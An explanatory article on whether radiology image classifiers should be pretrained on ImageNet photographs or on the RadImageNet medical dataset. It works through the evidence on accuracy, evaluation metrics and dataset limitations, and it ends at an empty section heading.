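# Pretraining radiology classifiers on medical or natural images: RadImageNet and the evidence on accuracy and fairness

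## How radiology classifiers are pretrained and judged

A radiology classifier is a program that takes a medical scan and returns a score for a finding such as pneumonia, a fracture or a tumour. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs labelled images through the network, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers usually start with a network that someone has already trained on a much larger image collection and continue training it. The earlier stage is called pretraining, the larger collection is the source dataset, and the whole practice is called transfer learning.

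Radiology classifiers are usually pretrained on ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.3 million labelled photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects. In *RadImageNet*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing it with a dataset of 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, and reported better results on eight diagnostic tasks. Later groups have often found that ImageNet pretraining gives better results.

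Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that flags pneumonia in new patients, and it has 2,000 chest radiographs (plain X-ray images) that a radiologist has labeled as showing pneumonia or not.

### Why not start from random weights

ResNet50, a common network design, has about 23.5 million weights, and the hospital has 2,000 images for training them. If the weights start at random values, the network can overfit, meaning that it fits quirks of those images and then does badly on new patients.

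In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues measured how much pretraining helps a network detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. With 5,000 training images, starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones raised ResNet50's AUROC (the chance that it scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one) from 92.2% to 94.6%. With the full dataset of around 200,000 images, the gain was only 0.3 points. A simpler network about a third the size of ResNet50 reached 93.6% from random weights on the same 5,000 images, and pretraining added only 0.3 points to that. A hospital could therefore train a small network from scratch instead, though in this experiment the pretrained ResNet50 still scored one point higher.

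More recent evidence also supports pretraining for small datasets. Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (2026), in *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?*, trained five network designs on 944 chest CT images in four classes, with ten runs each. All five performed better when they started from ImageNet weights than from random weights. MobileNetV3-Large never exceeded 25% accuracy from random weights, the rate expected from guessing among four classes.

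The hospital receives the weights from pretraining but none of the images. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) gives the standard account of why these weights are useful: the early layers capture generic edges and textures, which occur in radiographs as well as everyday photographs. Later layers combine these into larger patterns that depend more on the source images. Developers replace the last layer because it sorts patterns into the source dataset's categories, which the hospital doesn't need. Raghu and colleagues found that the sensible magnitudes of pretrained weights can by themselves speed up training.

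### Network designs and kinds of pretraining

Most of the research uses two families of network. The first, convolutional networks, slides the same small filters across the whole image, so a pattern produces the same response in the left lung as in the right. Each further layer draws on a wider area of the image. ResNet50, DenseNet121 and InceptionV3 are all convolutional networks.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches. At every layer, it computes how strongly each patch bears on every other. It assumes much less about how images work than a convolutional network such as ResNet50 and has to learn more from data, so it depends more on pretraining. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) tested both types on five medical datasets. On two of them,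 a small transformer did worse than ResNet50 without pretraining but gained more from it. On the chest radiographs of CheXpert, starting from ImageNet weights raised the transformer's AUROC from 0.740 to 0.792 and ResNet50's from 0.796 to 0.800. On 3,662 retinal images, scored by agreement with the correct grade, the transformer rose from 0.684 to 0.894 and ResNet50 from 0.845 to 0.888.

Pretraining can be supervised or self-supervised. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict each source image's label, which is one of 1,000 object categories in ImageNet and one of 165 combinations of body region and finding in RadImageNet. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels. The DINO family of methods, for example, trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Because nobody has to annotate the images, self-supervised pretraining can use far larger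 collections. DINOv2 learned from about 142 million natural images. RAD-DINO, one of the encoders in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026), learned in a similar way from about 880,000 chest radiographs.

The pretraining method can matter even when the source images are non-medical. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised ImageNet weights with DINOv3, a newer self-supervised model also pretrained without medical images. On six adult datasets, with a modern convolutional network and images of 512 × 512 pixels, DINOv3 scored 0.1 to 0.9 AUROC points higher. These gains are modest, but they complicate comparisons of source datasets. If one network was pretrained with labels and the other without, the images are only part of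 the difference between them.

### How scans differ from photographs

A radiological image normally has one brightness value per pixel, whereas a photograph has three colour values. Developers usually use that one value for all three channels of a network built for colour images. Mei and colleagues suggest that pretraining on greyscale images gives more generalizable filters in the network's first layers.

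Types of medical scan also differ from one another. A chest radiograph projects the whole depth of the chest onto one plane. As Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) point out in *PadChest*, the heart looks larger when the beam enters from the front of the body than from the back, and a classifier can mistake that for disease. CT combines X-ray measurements from many angles into cross-sectional slices. MRI builds slices from radio signals that hydrogen atoms give off in a strong magnetic field, and ultrasound forms a grainy picture from echoes. RadImageNet contains CT, MRI and ultrasound images but no radiographs, so for the hospital in the example, even the "medical" source dataset contains a different kind of picture.

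An ImageNet photograph usually has one clear subject, whereas Raghu and colleagues describe how the sign of pneumonia in a chest radiograph may be a local white patch in an image that otherwise looks like any other chest. Radiology tasks also have fewer categories, typically 5 to 14 findings compared with ImageNet's 1,000, and the hospital needs only one.

Low image resolution makes small signs harder to detect. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, give the usual size of a chest radiograph as about 2000 × 3000 pixels. Many pretrained networks take 224 × 224 images, which have less than 1% as many pixels, so a spot 60 pixels across in the original shrinks to between 4 and 7 pixels. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that moving from 224 to 512 pixels helped most with small focal lesions and findings that depend on a boundary, and hardly at all with large structures. A further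 increase to 1024 pixels produced a significant gain in only 2 of 15 comparisons.

### Adapting the network to the hospital's images

The option that takes the least computation is linear probing, which freezes the encoder (everything except the last layer) and trains only a new last layer. ResNet50's encoder turns each image into 2,048 numbers, so a last layer that classifies pneumonia as present or absent has 2,049 weights to fit (one per number, plus a constant) instead of 23.5 million. With very little data, this may be the only sensible option. *GazeRIB* (2026) had 80 radiographs for training and froze the encoder because updating every weight would risk overfitting.

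Partial fine-tuning unfreezes only some layers. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) trained the last block of a small ResNet together with its classifier, while Mei and colleagues unfroze the top ten layers. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, usually in small steps so that training does not erase what the network learned in pretraining.

For 2,000 images, the evidence leans towards full fine-tuning. Mei and colleagues tried all three approaches on datasets ranging from 349 thyroid ultrasound images to more than 570,000 head CT images, and unfreezing all layers consistently worked best. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that frozen features from a model with 7 billion weights did worse than fully fine-tuned networks with fewer than 90 million, although their adult training sets held between 15,000 and 153,000 images, far more than the hospital has.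 The title of *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* describes a likely drawback of freezing, since the last layer can't recover a faint opacity that the encoder has discarded.

Many comparisons of source datasets keep the encoder frozen. *DINOv2 for PET* (2026), which compares encoders on PET scans (images of where a radioactive tracer collects in the body), does this so that any difference in results reflects the pretraining data. This makes the experiment cleaner, but the results may not apply to a hospital that fine-tunes the whole network. Fine-tuning can make up for a poor start, so a gap between two frozen encoders may narrow or vanish once every weight can change.

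Comparisons of frozen encoders don't always isolate the effect of the pretraining images either. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) trained last layers on frozen encoders for 21 chest findings. For air in the space around the lung, an ImageNet ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 0.75, and XrayCLIP, an encoder trained on medical images with accompanying text, reached 0.96. Some of that difference may come from XrayCLIP's transformer architecture and the text it was trained on, rather than from the choice of images.

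### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier gives each image a score, say between 0 and 1. In a hypothetical example, the hospital tests its classifier on nine images it kept out of training. The four images with pneumonia score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The five without pneumonia score 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC measures how well the scores rank the images. There are 4 × 5 = 20 ways to pair an image with pneumonia and one without, and in 15 of them the pneumonia image has the higher score, so the AUROC is 15/20, or 0.75. The interpretation of AUROC as the probability of a correct ranking goes back to *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982). AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a model with no predictive ability (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions*, 2024). Many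 papers multiply AUROC by 100 and report it in points.

Doctors need more than a ranking to decide which patients to act on, so the hospital must pick a decision threshold, the score at or above which an image counts as positive. At that threshold, sensitivity is the share of pneumonia images that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of images without pneumonia that it flags.

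| Decision threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.30 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Lowering the threshold catches more pneumonia but also produces more false positives. Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the same 0.75. Choosing a threshold is a clinical decision. *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of trauma care, where screening may require high sensitivity and confirming a diagnosis may require few false positives.

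A model can have a good AUROC and still make many errors at the threshold used to flag patients. Halving all nine scores leaves the ranking and the AUROC of 0.75 unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 then flags nobody. This can happen to one group of patients and not another, so fairness studies examine error rates as well as AUROC. The meaning of an error also depends on the label. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that when the label is "No Finding", a false positive is a sick patient whom the model has classified as healthy.

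Small test sets make AUROC estimates less precise. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues had 1,397 test images for their one children's dataset, and AUROCs there had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, compared with 0.1 or 0.2 on the largest adult sets. If the hospital held back a few hundred of its 2,000 images for testing, its estimates would be even more uncertain, and it could not reliably detect a one-point advantage of one source dataset over another.

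### The public chest radiograph datasets

Researchers therefore test on public collections, and four of them recur.

| Dataset | Where the images come from | Images | Patients | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health, Bethesda | 112,120 | 30,805 | No |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 224,316 | 65,240 | Yes |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 377,110 | 65,379 | Yes, through linked hospital records |
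| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante | over 160,000 | about 67,000 | No |

The CheXpert figures come from *CheXpert* (2019), and the MIMIC-CXR figures come from *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). ChestX-ray14 is an enlarged version of the dataset that Wang and colleagues built.

Any finding about race rests on data from two American hospitals, and their records have gaps. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) could match only 79.0% of its MIMIC-CXR patients to a record of race or ethnicity. Yang and colleagues report that Black patients make up 15.6% of patients in MIMIC-CXR and 5.4% in CheXpert, which leaves few Black patients with any one disease.

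The labels can also be wrong, because software extracted most of them from radiologists' written reports. When Wang and colleagues checked their software against human annotations, 66% of its pneumonia labels were correct. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) reports that the software used for CheXpert marked pneumonia as present on 6,042 training images and as uncertain on 18,771. The same group found that its best pneumonia labels scored 0.44 out of 1 against radiologists who had judged the images directly. PadChest's labels are better, since physicians labelled 27% of its reports by hand, but Bustos and colleagues add that diagnosing pneumonia also requires laboratory tests, symptoms and clinical judgement. A high AUROC for pneumonia on these datasets means that a classifier agrees closely with the labels that software extracted from the reports.

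### Three views on the source dataset

Mei and colleagues would pretrain a classifier on a broad mix of radiology images because these resemble the target images more than photographs do. Others would stay with photographs because *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina, 2023) found that networks pretrained on ImageNet tended to outperform those pretrained on RadImageNet across seven medical tasks. Some, including the RAD-DINO team, pretrain on radiographs so that the pretraining images are the same type the classifier will read.

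## The case for radiology images: RadImageNet and its results

### The argument

Mei and colleagues wanted to address a shortage of public medical images for pretraining. Large collections are rare because someone has to remove the patients' identities and specialists have to label the findings. The collections the group listed are each narrow in some way. Most participants in the UK Biobank are healthy. The lung screening collection in the Cancer Imaging Archive covers 53,454 people, but only with low-dose CT. ChestX-ray8 has only eight disease labels and one type of image.

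The group argued that successful transfer needs a reasonably large source dataset, varied images, and some similarity between source and target images. ImageNet is large and varied, but a photograph of a dog has little in common with an MRI slice of a knee. A radiology dataset as large as ImageNet would meet all three requirements. The group also cited three earlier studies as evidence that medical source data can outperform ImageNet. In one of them, Xie and Richmond pretrained on ImageNet photographs converted to greyscale, which tests the effect of colour more than that of medical content.

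If RadImageNet helps because its images are similar to those in the target task, its advantage should increase with that similarity. The paper's eight tasks allow a rough check.

### Building the dataset

The labels came from ordinary clinical work at one outpatient radiology facility between January 2005 and January 2020. A CT or MRI study can contain hundreds of slices, and a radiologist who finds something often marks the few that show it best, known as key images. At this facility, the radiologist also labelled the finding in each key image and drew a region around it. The twenty radiologists who did this were all board-certified and subspecialty-trained, with 1 to 40 years of experience since. Mei and colleagues extracted the images and labels afterwards, so they didn't have to pay specialists to annotate a million images. Each label also reflects the judgement of someone who was reading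 the whole study.

A key image could come from any viewing plane or MRI sequence, as long as it clearly showed a substantial abnormality, so faint or doubtful findings are probably rarer in RadImageNet than in a hospital's daily work.

The group then added normal studies by searching the facility's archive for reports whose conclusion contained "normal" or "unremarkable". A radiologist reviewed the reports and dropped any study with even a minor abnormality. This left 8,528 studies with 263,039 images, about a fifth of the dataset. The group kept every image from these studies, around 31 per study, but only the slices a radiologist had picked from the abnormal ones. A network could therefore learn to classify a slice from the very edge of an organ as normal, whatever the tissue looks like, because such slices are more likely to come from normal studies.

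The 1.35 million images come from 131,872 patients, about ten each, and cover 11 body regions.

| Image type | Body regions in RadImageNet |
|---|---|
| CT | Chest, abdomen, pelvis |
| MRI | Ankle, foot, knee, hip, shoulder, brain, spine, abdomen, pelvis |
| Ultrasound | Abdomen, pelvis, thyroid |

The group aimed to make RadImageNet roughly as large as the standard version of ImageNet, so that a difference in results would not simply reflect a difference in size. The two datasets are less comparable than their totals suggest, because neighbouring slices from one patient look much alike, while most ImageNet photographs show different objects. RadImageNet has no radiographs, breast images or head CT. Its chest CT images are the closest match to the hospital's chest radiographs.

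The main text of the article gives the number of patients but not their age, sex or race. Those details are also missing from Mei and colleagues' dataset card in the Radiological Society of North America's catalogue, dated November 2025. Outside researchers can't easily recover them, because the de-identification left no link between the patients, the facility and the people who received the data. All the patients attended one outpatient facility, so the dataset probably includes few people in intensive care. Testing whether RadImageNet pretraining works less well for some groups requires a target dataset that records those groups, such as CheXpert.

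### Training the networks

Mei and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on these images: ResNet50, DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. All four started from random weights rather than weights learned from photographs. The researchers shrank every image to 224 × 224 pixels and trained each network to choose the correct one of the 165 labels. They used 75% of the images for training, 10% for choosing between versions of a network and 15% for testing. They kept all of a patient's images in the same set because a network could otherwise score well by recognising a patient it had already seen.

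According to the RadImageNet repository, the networks' first choice of label was correct for 72.3% to 74.0% of images, and the correct label was among their first five choices for 92.7% to 96.1%. Random guessing among the 165 labels would be correct 0.6% of the time. The networks are still not diagnostic tools. Mei and colleagues report that the networks and radiologists performed similarly but poorly when diagnosing from single images, and attribute this to the lack of the other information radiologists normally use.

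### Twenty-four settings for each task

Mei and colleagues compared the two sets of starting weights on eight diagnostic tasks from other datasets. For each task, they trained all four networks from both RadImageNet and ImageNet weights, using the same six training setups for each. The setups differed in how much of the network was trained and in the learning rate, which sets how far each weight moves in one step.

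| What training could change | Learning rates |
|---|---|
| All layers | 0.001 and 0.0001 |
| The top ten layers | 0.01 and 0.001 |
| Only the new last layers | 0.01 and 0.001 |

The group combined four networks, three degrees of unfreezing and two learning rates, giving 24 settings. Each run went through the training images 30 times at 256 × 256 pixels, and the group kept the version with the lowest error on the validation images. For the four smallest tasks, they used fivefold cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts and testing on each in turn. This makes better use of a few hundred images than a single small test set would.

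The main result for each task is the mean AUROC over all 24 settings. That average includes settings a developer would try once and discard, so it is harder to use as a guide for anyone who tunes a model properly. The comparison also leaves out networks trained on the target task from random weights. Neither kind of pretraining may have helped much on the largest task, which has more than half a million images, since Raghu and colleagues found that the benefit nearly disappeared with around 200,000 images.

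### The eight results

The table gives differences in AUROC points. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the 24 settings.

| Task | Images | RadImageNet | ImageNet | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant or benign thyroid nodule, ultrasound | 349 | 0.85 ± 0.09 | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 9.4 | 2.6 to 16.2 |
| Malignant or benign breast lesion, ultrasound | 780 | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0.90 ± 0.10 | 4.0 | −0.6 to 8.7 |
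| Tear of the anterior cruciate ligament, knee MRI | 1,021 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.91 ± 0.08 | 4.8 | 1.7 to 8.8 |
| Meniscal tear, knee MRI | 4,201 | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 4.5 | 1.8 to 7.1 |
| COVID-19 or not, chest CT | 9,050 | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.09 | 6.1 | 2.2 to 10.0 |
| Pneumonia or not, chest radiograph | 26,684 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 1.9 | −0.2 to 4.0 |
| COVID-19 or other pneumonia, chest CT | 58,766 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.95 ± 0.07 | 1.7 | −1.4 to 4.7 |
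| Bleeding inside the skull, head CT | 573,614 | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.9 | −1.7 to 3.4 |

RadImageNet weights scored higher on all eight tasks, and their results varied less across settings. The row for ligament tears is slightly inconsistent, because means of 0.97 and 0.91 imply a gap of at least 5 points even allowing for rounding, but the stated difference is 4.8.

Mei and colleagues emphasise that the gains were larger on small datasets, which is true except for the first COVID-19 task. But three of the four small tasks overlap heavily with RadImageNet's labels, which include thyroid nodules, ligament injuries and meniscus injuries. A network pretrained on RadImageNet had therefore already learned from labelled examples to recognise roughly the findings these tasks involve. The gains on these three tasks could come from the shortage of target images, the overlap in labels, or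 both.

Breast ultrasound helps a little to separate the two. The dataset has only 780 images, and RadImageNet contains ultrasound but no breast images. The gain was 4.0 points, less than half the gain for thyroid nodules, and its interval includes zero. The smaller gain fits the similarity argument, but the evidence comes from a single dataset.

### Pneumonia on chest radiographs

The pneumonia task is the closest to the hospital's. It has 6,012 radiographs with pneumonia and 20,672 without. The mean AUROC was 0.85 with RadImageNet weights and 0.83 with ImageNet weights, which means that out of every hundred pairs of one radiograph with pneumonia and one without, about two more were ranked correctly. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.0 points, so the data are compatible with no average advantage or one about twice as large as observed.

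Mei and colleagues read this result more favourably. They accept that RadImageNet's images had low similarity to the target images, but suggest that their variety and the larger size of the target dataset made up for it. They also list pneumonia, breast ultrasound and head CT as the three tasks for which RadImageNet lacked some of the relevant diagnoses, body regions or image types. They conclude from the gains on these tasks that the models are applicable to medical datasets "regardless of modalities, anatomic regions, and classes."

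That conclusion is stronger than the results support. All three intervals include zero, and the gains (4.0, 1.9 and 0.9 points) are among the smaller ones in the table. On this evidence, a hospital with 2,000 chest radiographs has some reason to try RadImageNet weights but no strong reason to expect better results from them.

### Intervals that include zero beside P values below .001

The intervals for four of the eight tasks include zero: breast lesions, pneumonia, COVID-19 against other pneumonia, and bleeding in the skull. Yet Mei and colleagues give a P value below .001 for every task. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and a 95% interval that includes zero normally goes with a P value above .05. Taken at face value, the intervals imply a P value of about .08 for pneumonia and about .5 for bleeding in the skull.

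The article attributes both the intervals and the P values to the DeLong method, which compares the AUROCs of two models on the same test images. But the method can't have produced the intervals, because the test set for bleeding in the skull has about 86,000 images, and an interval calculated from that many would be much narrower than 5 points.

The published standard deviations point to a different source. Suppose you treat the 24 AUROCs from each set of weights as independent measurements and compute the usual interval for a difference between two means:

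difference ± 1.96 × √((s₁² + s₂²) / 24)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations for RadImageNet and ImageNet. For bleeding in the skull they are 4 and 5 points, so the formula gives 0.9 ± 2.6, or −1.7 to 3.5, compared with a published interval of −1.7 to 3.4. For pneumonia it gives −0.3 to 4.1, compared with −0.2 to 4.0. The formula reproduces all eight intervals to within about a quarter of a point except the one for ligament tears, where the stated difference was already inconsistent.

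So the intervals almost certainly measure how much the results varied between settings. The P values, if they come from the DeLong method, measure whether the networks differ on these test images, and a very large test set can make even a trivial difference statistically significant. The intervals are therefore more useful to a developer choosing starting weights.

Each setting was run from both sets of weights, so the 24 results form pairs, but the formula for the intervals doesn't account for this. If a setting that suits one set of weights also tends to suit the other, comparing within pairs would give narrower intervals, and some of the four might then exclude zero. The intervals also don't account for the small number of patients in some test sets, and doing so would make them wider. The thyroid dataset, for example, has only 61 benign images in total.

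### Do the networks look at the lesion?

Mei and colleagues also checked whether the networks' predictions depended on the right part of the image. They used Grad-CAM, which finds the patterns in a network's last convolutional layer that most influenced the score and makes a heatmap of where they occur in the image. The thyroid and breast datasets include lesion outlines, so the group could compare these with the hot area, defined as all pixels above a fixed value of 180.

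They measured the overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 0 when the areas don't overlap and 1 when they match exactly.

| Lesion | ImageNet | RadImageNet | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid nodule | 0.175 | 0.288 | 0.113 | 64.6% |
| Breast lesion | 0.140 | 0.163 | 0.023 | 16.4% |

A Dice score of 0.288 is low. If the highlighted area and the nodule were the same size, less than a third of each would overlap. The abstract gives only the relative gains, and "improved by 64.6%" makes the localisation sound accurate. On breast lesions, both sets of weights did badly, and their scores differed by about 0.02.

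The method explains some of this. In ResNet50, the last convolutional layer divides a 256 × 256 image into an 8 × 8 grid, which is too coarse to trace a small nodule. A network might also diagnose a lesion correctly from one irregular edge, and it would then score poorly against an outline of the whole lesion. These problems affect both sets of weights, so the thyroid comparison is still some evidence that RadImageNet pretraining moved the networks' attention towards the nodule. That doesn't mean their diagnoses were safer. In the group's example of a malignant breast lesion, the RadImageNet and ImageNet networks both gave the correct answer with 99.9% confidence.

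### Limitations that the group acknowledge

Most of the limitations that Mei and colleagues list concern the pretraining images. Some images show several abnormalities but carry one label, so a network could be marked wrong for naming a finding that is present. Radiologists had drawn regions around the findings, but the group did not use those regions. Shrinking the images may have hidden small abnormalities. The 165 categories combine diagnostic codes with visual appearance, so they don't correspond to diagnoses a doctor would make. RadImageNet also has fewer categories than ImageNet.

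The group proposed that future versions include sharper images and more categories, use the drawn regions, and add radiographs and PET. They also planned further fine-tuning comparisons with standard pretrained models. *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published the article in July 2022, with a commentary by Cadrin-Chênevert in the same issue.

The later model card, *RadImageNet pretrained convolutional neural networks (CNNs)* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious than the article about where the weights apply. It restricts them to research and gives their domain as CT, MRI and ultrasound. It recommends them particularly for small target datasets, or where the image type or body region overlaps with the pretraining data. It also lists the absence of radiographs as a limitation. The hospital's dataset is small, but the card does not cover its type of image.

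### Free weights and the encoders that followed

Before 2022, a developer who wanted to start from radiology images usually had to find the images and pretrain a network on them. The RadImageNet repository now offers the weights of all four networks free, in formats for the two main programming libraries, and the images on request. A team that already uses ResNet50 can switch to the RadImageNet weights by loading a different file.

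Access to the images also let other groups pretrain in new ways. In *Radio DINO* (2025), Zedda, Loddo and Di Ruberto trained vision transformers on the RadImageNet images without using the 165 labels. They used DINO, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network, a copy whose weights slowly follow the student's. The resulting encoders, called RadioDINO, have from 5.8 million to 86 million weights.

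In a first test, on RadImageNet itself, Zedda and colleagues gave each image the label of the other image that the encoder placed closest to it. The small RadioDINO, pretrained on RadImageNet, was right 65.9% of the time, compared with 64.6% for a DINO encoder of the same size pretrained on photographs. General-purpose encoders ranged from 58.4% to 64.6%, a wider spread than that 1.3-point difference, so the choice of encoder and training method mattered more here than the choice of images.

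The group's second attempt used DINOv2, the successor to DINO, and produced worse features than the ordinary DINO pretrained on photographs. Zedda, Loddo and Di Ruberto (2026) returned to the problem in *OmniRad*, dropping the small crops that DINOv2 normally uses and keeping only the large ones. This roughly halved the training time and made training more stable. They then fine-tuned OmniRad and several other encoders on small public tasks. These are the AUROCs, in points, for encoders of the same size on two of those tasks.

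| Encoder | Pretraining images | Breast ultrasound (780 images) | Pneumonia radiographs (5,856 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Non-medical | 83.2 | 98.5 |
| DINOv3 | Non-medical | 94.1 | 98.7 |
| RadioDINO | RadImageNet | 95.5 | 98.9 |
| OmniRad | RadImageNet | 93.7 | 99.4 |

RadioDINO, which uses the same method as DINO but is pretrained on RadImageNet, scored 12 points higher than DINO on ultrasound and less than half a point higher on radiographs. This fits the similarity argument well, since RadImageNet includes ultrasound but not radiographs. But DINOv3, a non-medical model, closed most of the gap on ultrasound and scored slightly higher than OmniRad. How much a radiology dataset appears to help therefore depends on how good the non-medical model is.

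Every encoder in the table scored above 98 on the pneumonia radiographs, which leaves little room for differences. Zedda and colleagues report that OmniRad's advantage there was not statistically significant. It was significant for naming organs in abdominal CT slices, a type of image that RadImageNet also includes. On that task, OmniRad had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 81.0%, compared with 78.9% for the best DINOv3 model.

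RadioDINO's heatmaps were no better than those of the earlier networks. Zedda and colleagues, using a different threshold, measured a Dice score of 0.138 for RadioDINO on the breast ultrasound images, compared with about 0.11 for DINO. They warn that such heatmaps may not pick out the details radiologists rely on.

The RadioDINO weights are free to download, for instance as *RadioDino s8*, and other researchers have since used them. *Foundation model-enhanced multimodal radiomics for predicting response to chemo-immunotherapy* (2026) used RadioDINO to extract features from the CT scans of people with lung cancer. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026), in *M3-Score*, used it to evaluate generated scans. RadioDINO's features separated real brain MRI from generated images with an AUROC of 0.819, while features from an InceptionV3 pretrained on ImageNet reached 0.555, barely better than chance.

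Results outside the developers' own tests have been mixed. In a study by Woodland and colleagues, which Nishankar and colleagues themselves cite, rankings of image generators matched experts' rankings more closely when they were based on networks pretrained on ImageNet rather than RadImageNet. In *DINOv2 for PET*, OmniRad performed about as well as a DINOv2 pretrained on natural images. The free weights made it easy for others to repeat the original comparison, and Juodelyte and colleagues did so and got results that contradicted it.

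## The case for ImageNet: replications that reversed the result

The argument for pretraining on photographs is that they are varied. A network must learn many kinds of edges, textures and shapes to sort a thousand kinds of object, and fine-tuning may adapt these features to pneumonia as easily as it would adapt features learned from scans. If so, a medical source dataset has no automatic advantage, and a narrow one could do worse.

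### Evidence from before RadImageNet

Researchers disagreed before 2022 about whether medical or natural images were better for pretraining. *Cats, not CAT scans* (van den Brandt, Fok and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier review of 12 papers on the choice of source images. Three papers favoured medical images, three favoured non-medical ones, two found no difference, and the other four reached no firm conclusion.

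The group then compared nine source datasets on three medical tasks, including pneumonia on chest radiographs. ImageNet gave the highest AUROC on all three. A collection of only 5,640 photographs of textures came second on the chest radiographs.

Van den Brandt and colleagues also tested whether pretraining helps more when the source images resemble the target images. Five biomedical engineering students looked at nine random images from each dataset and described them by properties such as colour, texture and diversity. The distance between two datasets on these ratings correlated at only 0.24 with the gain from pretraining. For an automated measure of distance, the correlation was −0.11. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

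This experiment couldn't separate the effect of image content from the effect of dataset size. Its only radiology dataset for pretraining had 5,863 chest radiographs, and ImageNet is more than 200 times as large. RadImageNet made a fairer test possible because it is about as large as ImageNet.

### Seven tasks with ResNet50

Juodelyte and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50 from the public ImageNet and RadImageNet weights on seven datasets. Three (thyroid ultrasound, breast ultrasound and knee MRI) came from the original RadImageNet comparison. The other four contained chest radiographs, mammograms, close-up photographs of skin lesions, and microscope images of lymph node tissue.

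The group trained on five different splits of each dataset, with 80% of the images for training, 5% for deciding when to stop training and 15% for testing. Where the data identified patients, they kept each patient's images in the same part of the split. Every run used a low learning rate of 0.00001 and made at most 200 passes through the training images. They tried both training all layers from the start ("direct" in the table) and training the new last layer first, then all layers ("staged"). The table shows mean AUROCs in points.

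| Target task | Images | ImageNet, direct | ImageNet, staged | RadImageNet, direct | RadImageNet, staged | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid ultrasound | 480 | 64.9 | 67.8 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 94.3 | 95.1 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 85.2 |
| Chest radiographs | 5,856 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 97.9 |
| Mammograms | 3,568 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 74.3 | 70.4 | 68.3 |
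| Knee MRI | 5,222 | 96.5 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 95.4 | 93.2 |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| Lymph node tissue | 10,000 | 92.9 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 89.7 | 83.2 |

ImageNet weights gave the best result on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, knee MRI, RadImageNet led by 0.2 points. Knee MRI is also one of the tasks whose labels overlap with RadImageNet's own.

The largest gap between the best results, 4.7 points, is on lymph node tissue. That isn't a radiology task, and its images are in colour, so a network pretrained on greyscale scans starts at a disadvantage. Without the skin and tissue datasets, ImageNet is ahead on four of the five radiology tasks. The thyroid result is too noisy to be strong evidence, with standard deviations of 5 to 9 points, and random weights did slightly better there than RadImageNet weights.

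The training procedure also affected the comparison. Training the last layer first improved the ImageNet models' results on all seven tasks but lowered the RadImageNet models' results on five. ImageNet was ahead on all seven tasks with this step. Without it, ImageNet was ahead on five, tied on chest radiographs and behind on the knee task.

The chest radiographs are closest to the hospital's task, since their labels are "normal" and "pneumonia". The best ImageNet result was 99.0 and the best RadImageNet result was 98.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. A model that started from random weights reached 97.9, so pretraining could add little on this dataset. The patients were also children aged one to five, whose radiographs may not represent those of adults well.

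### The same thyroid images with different settings

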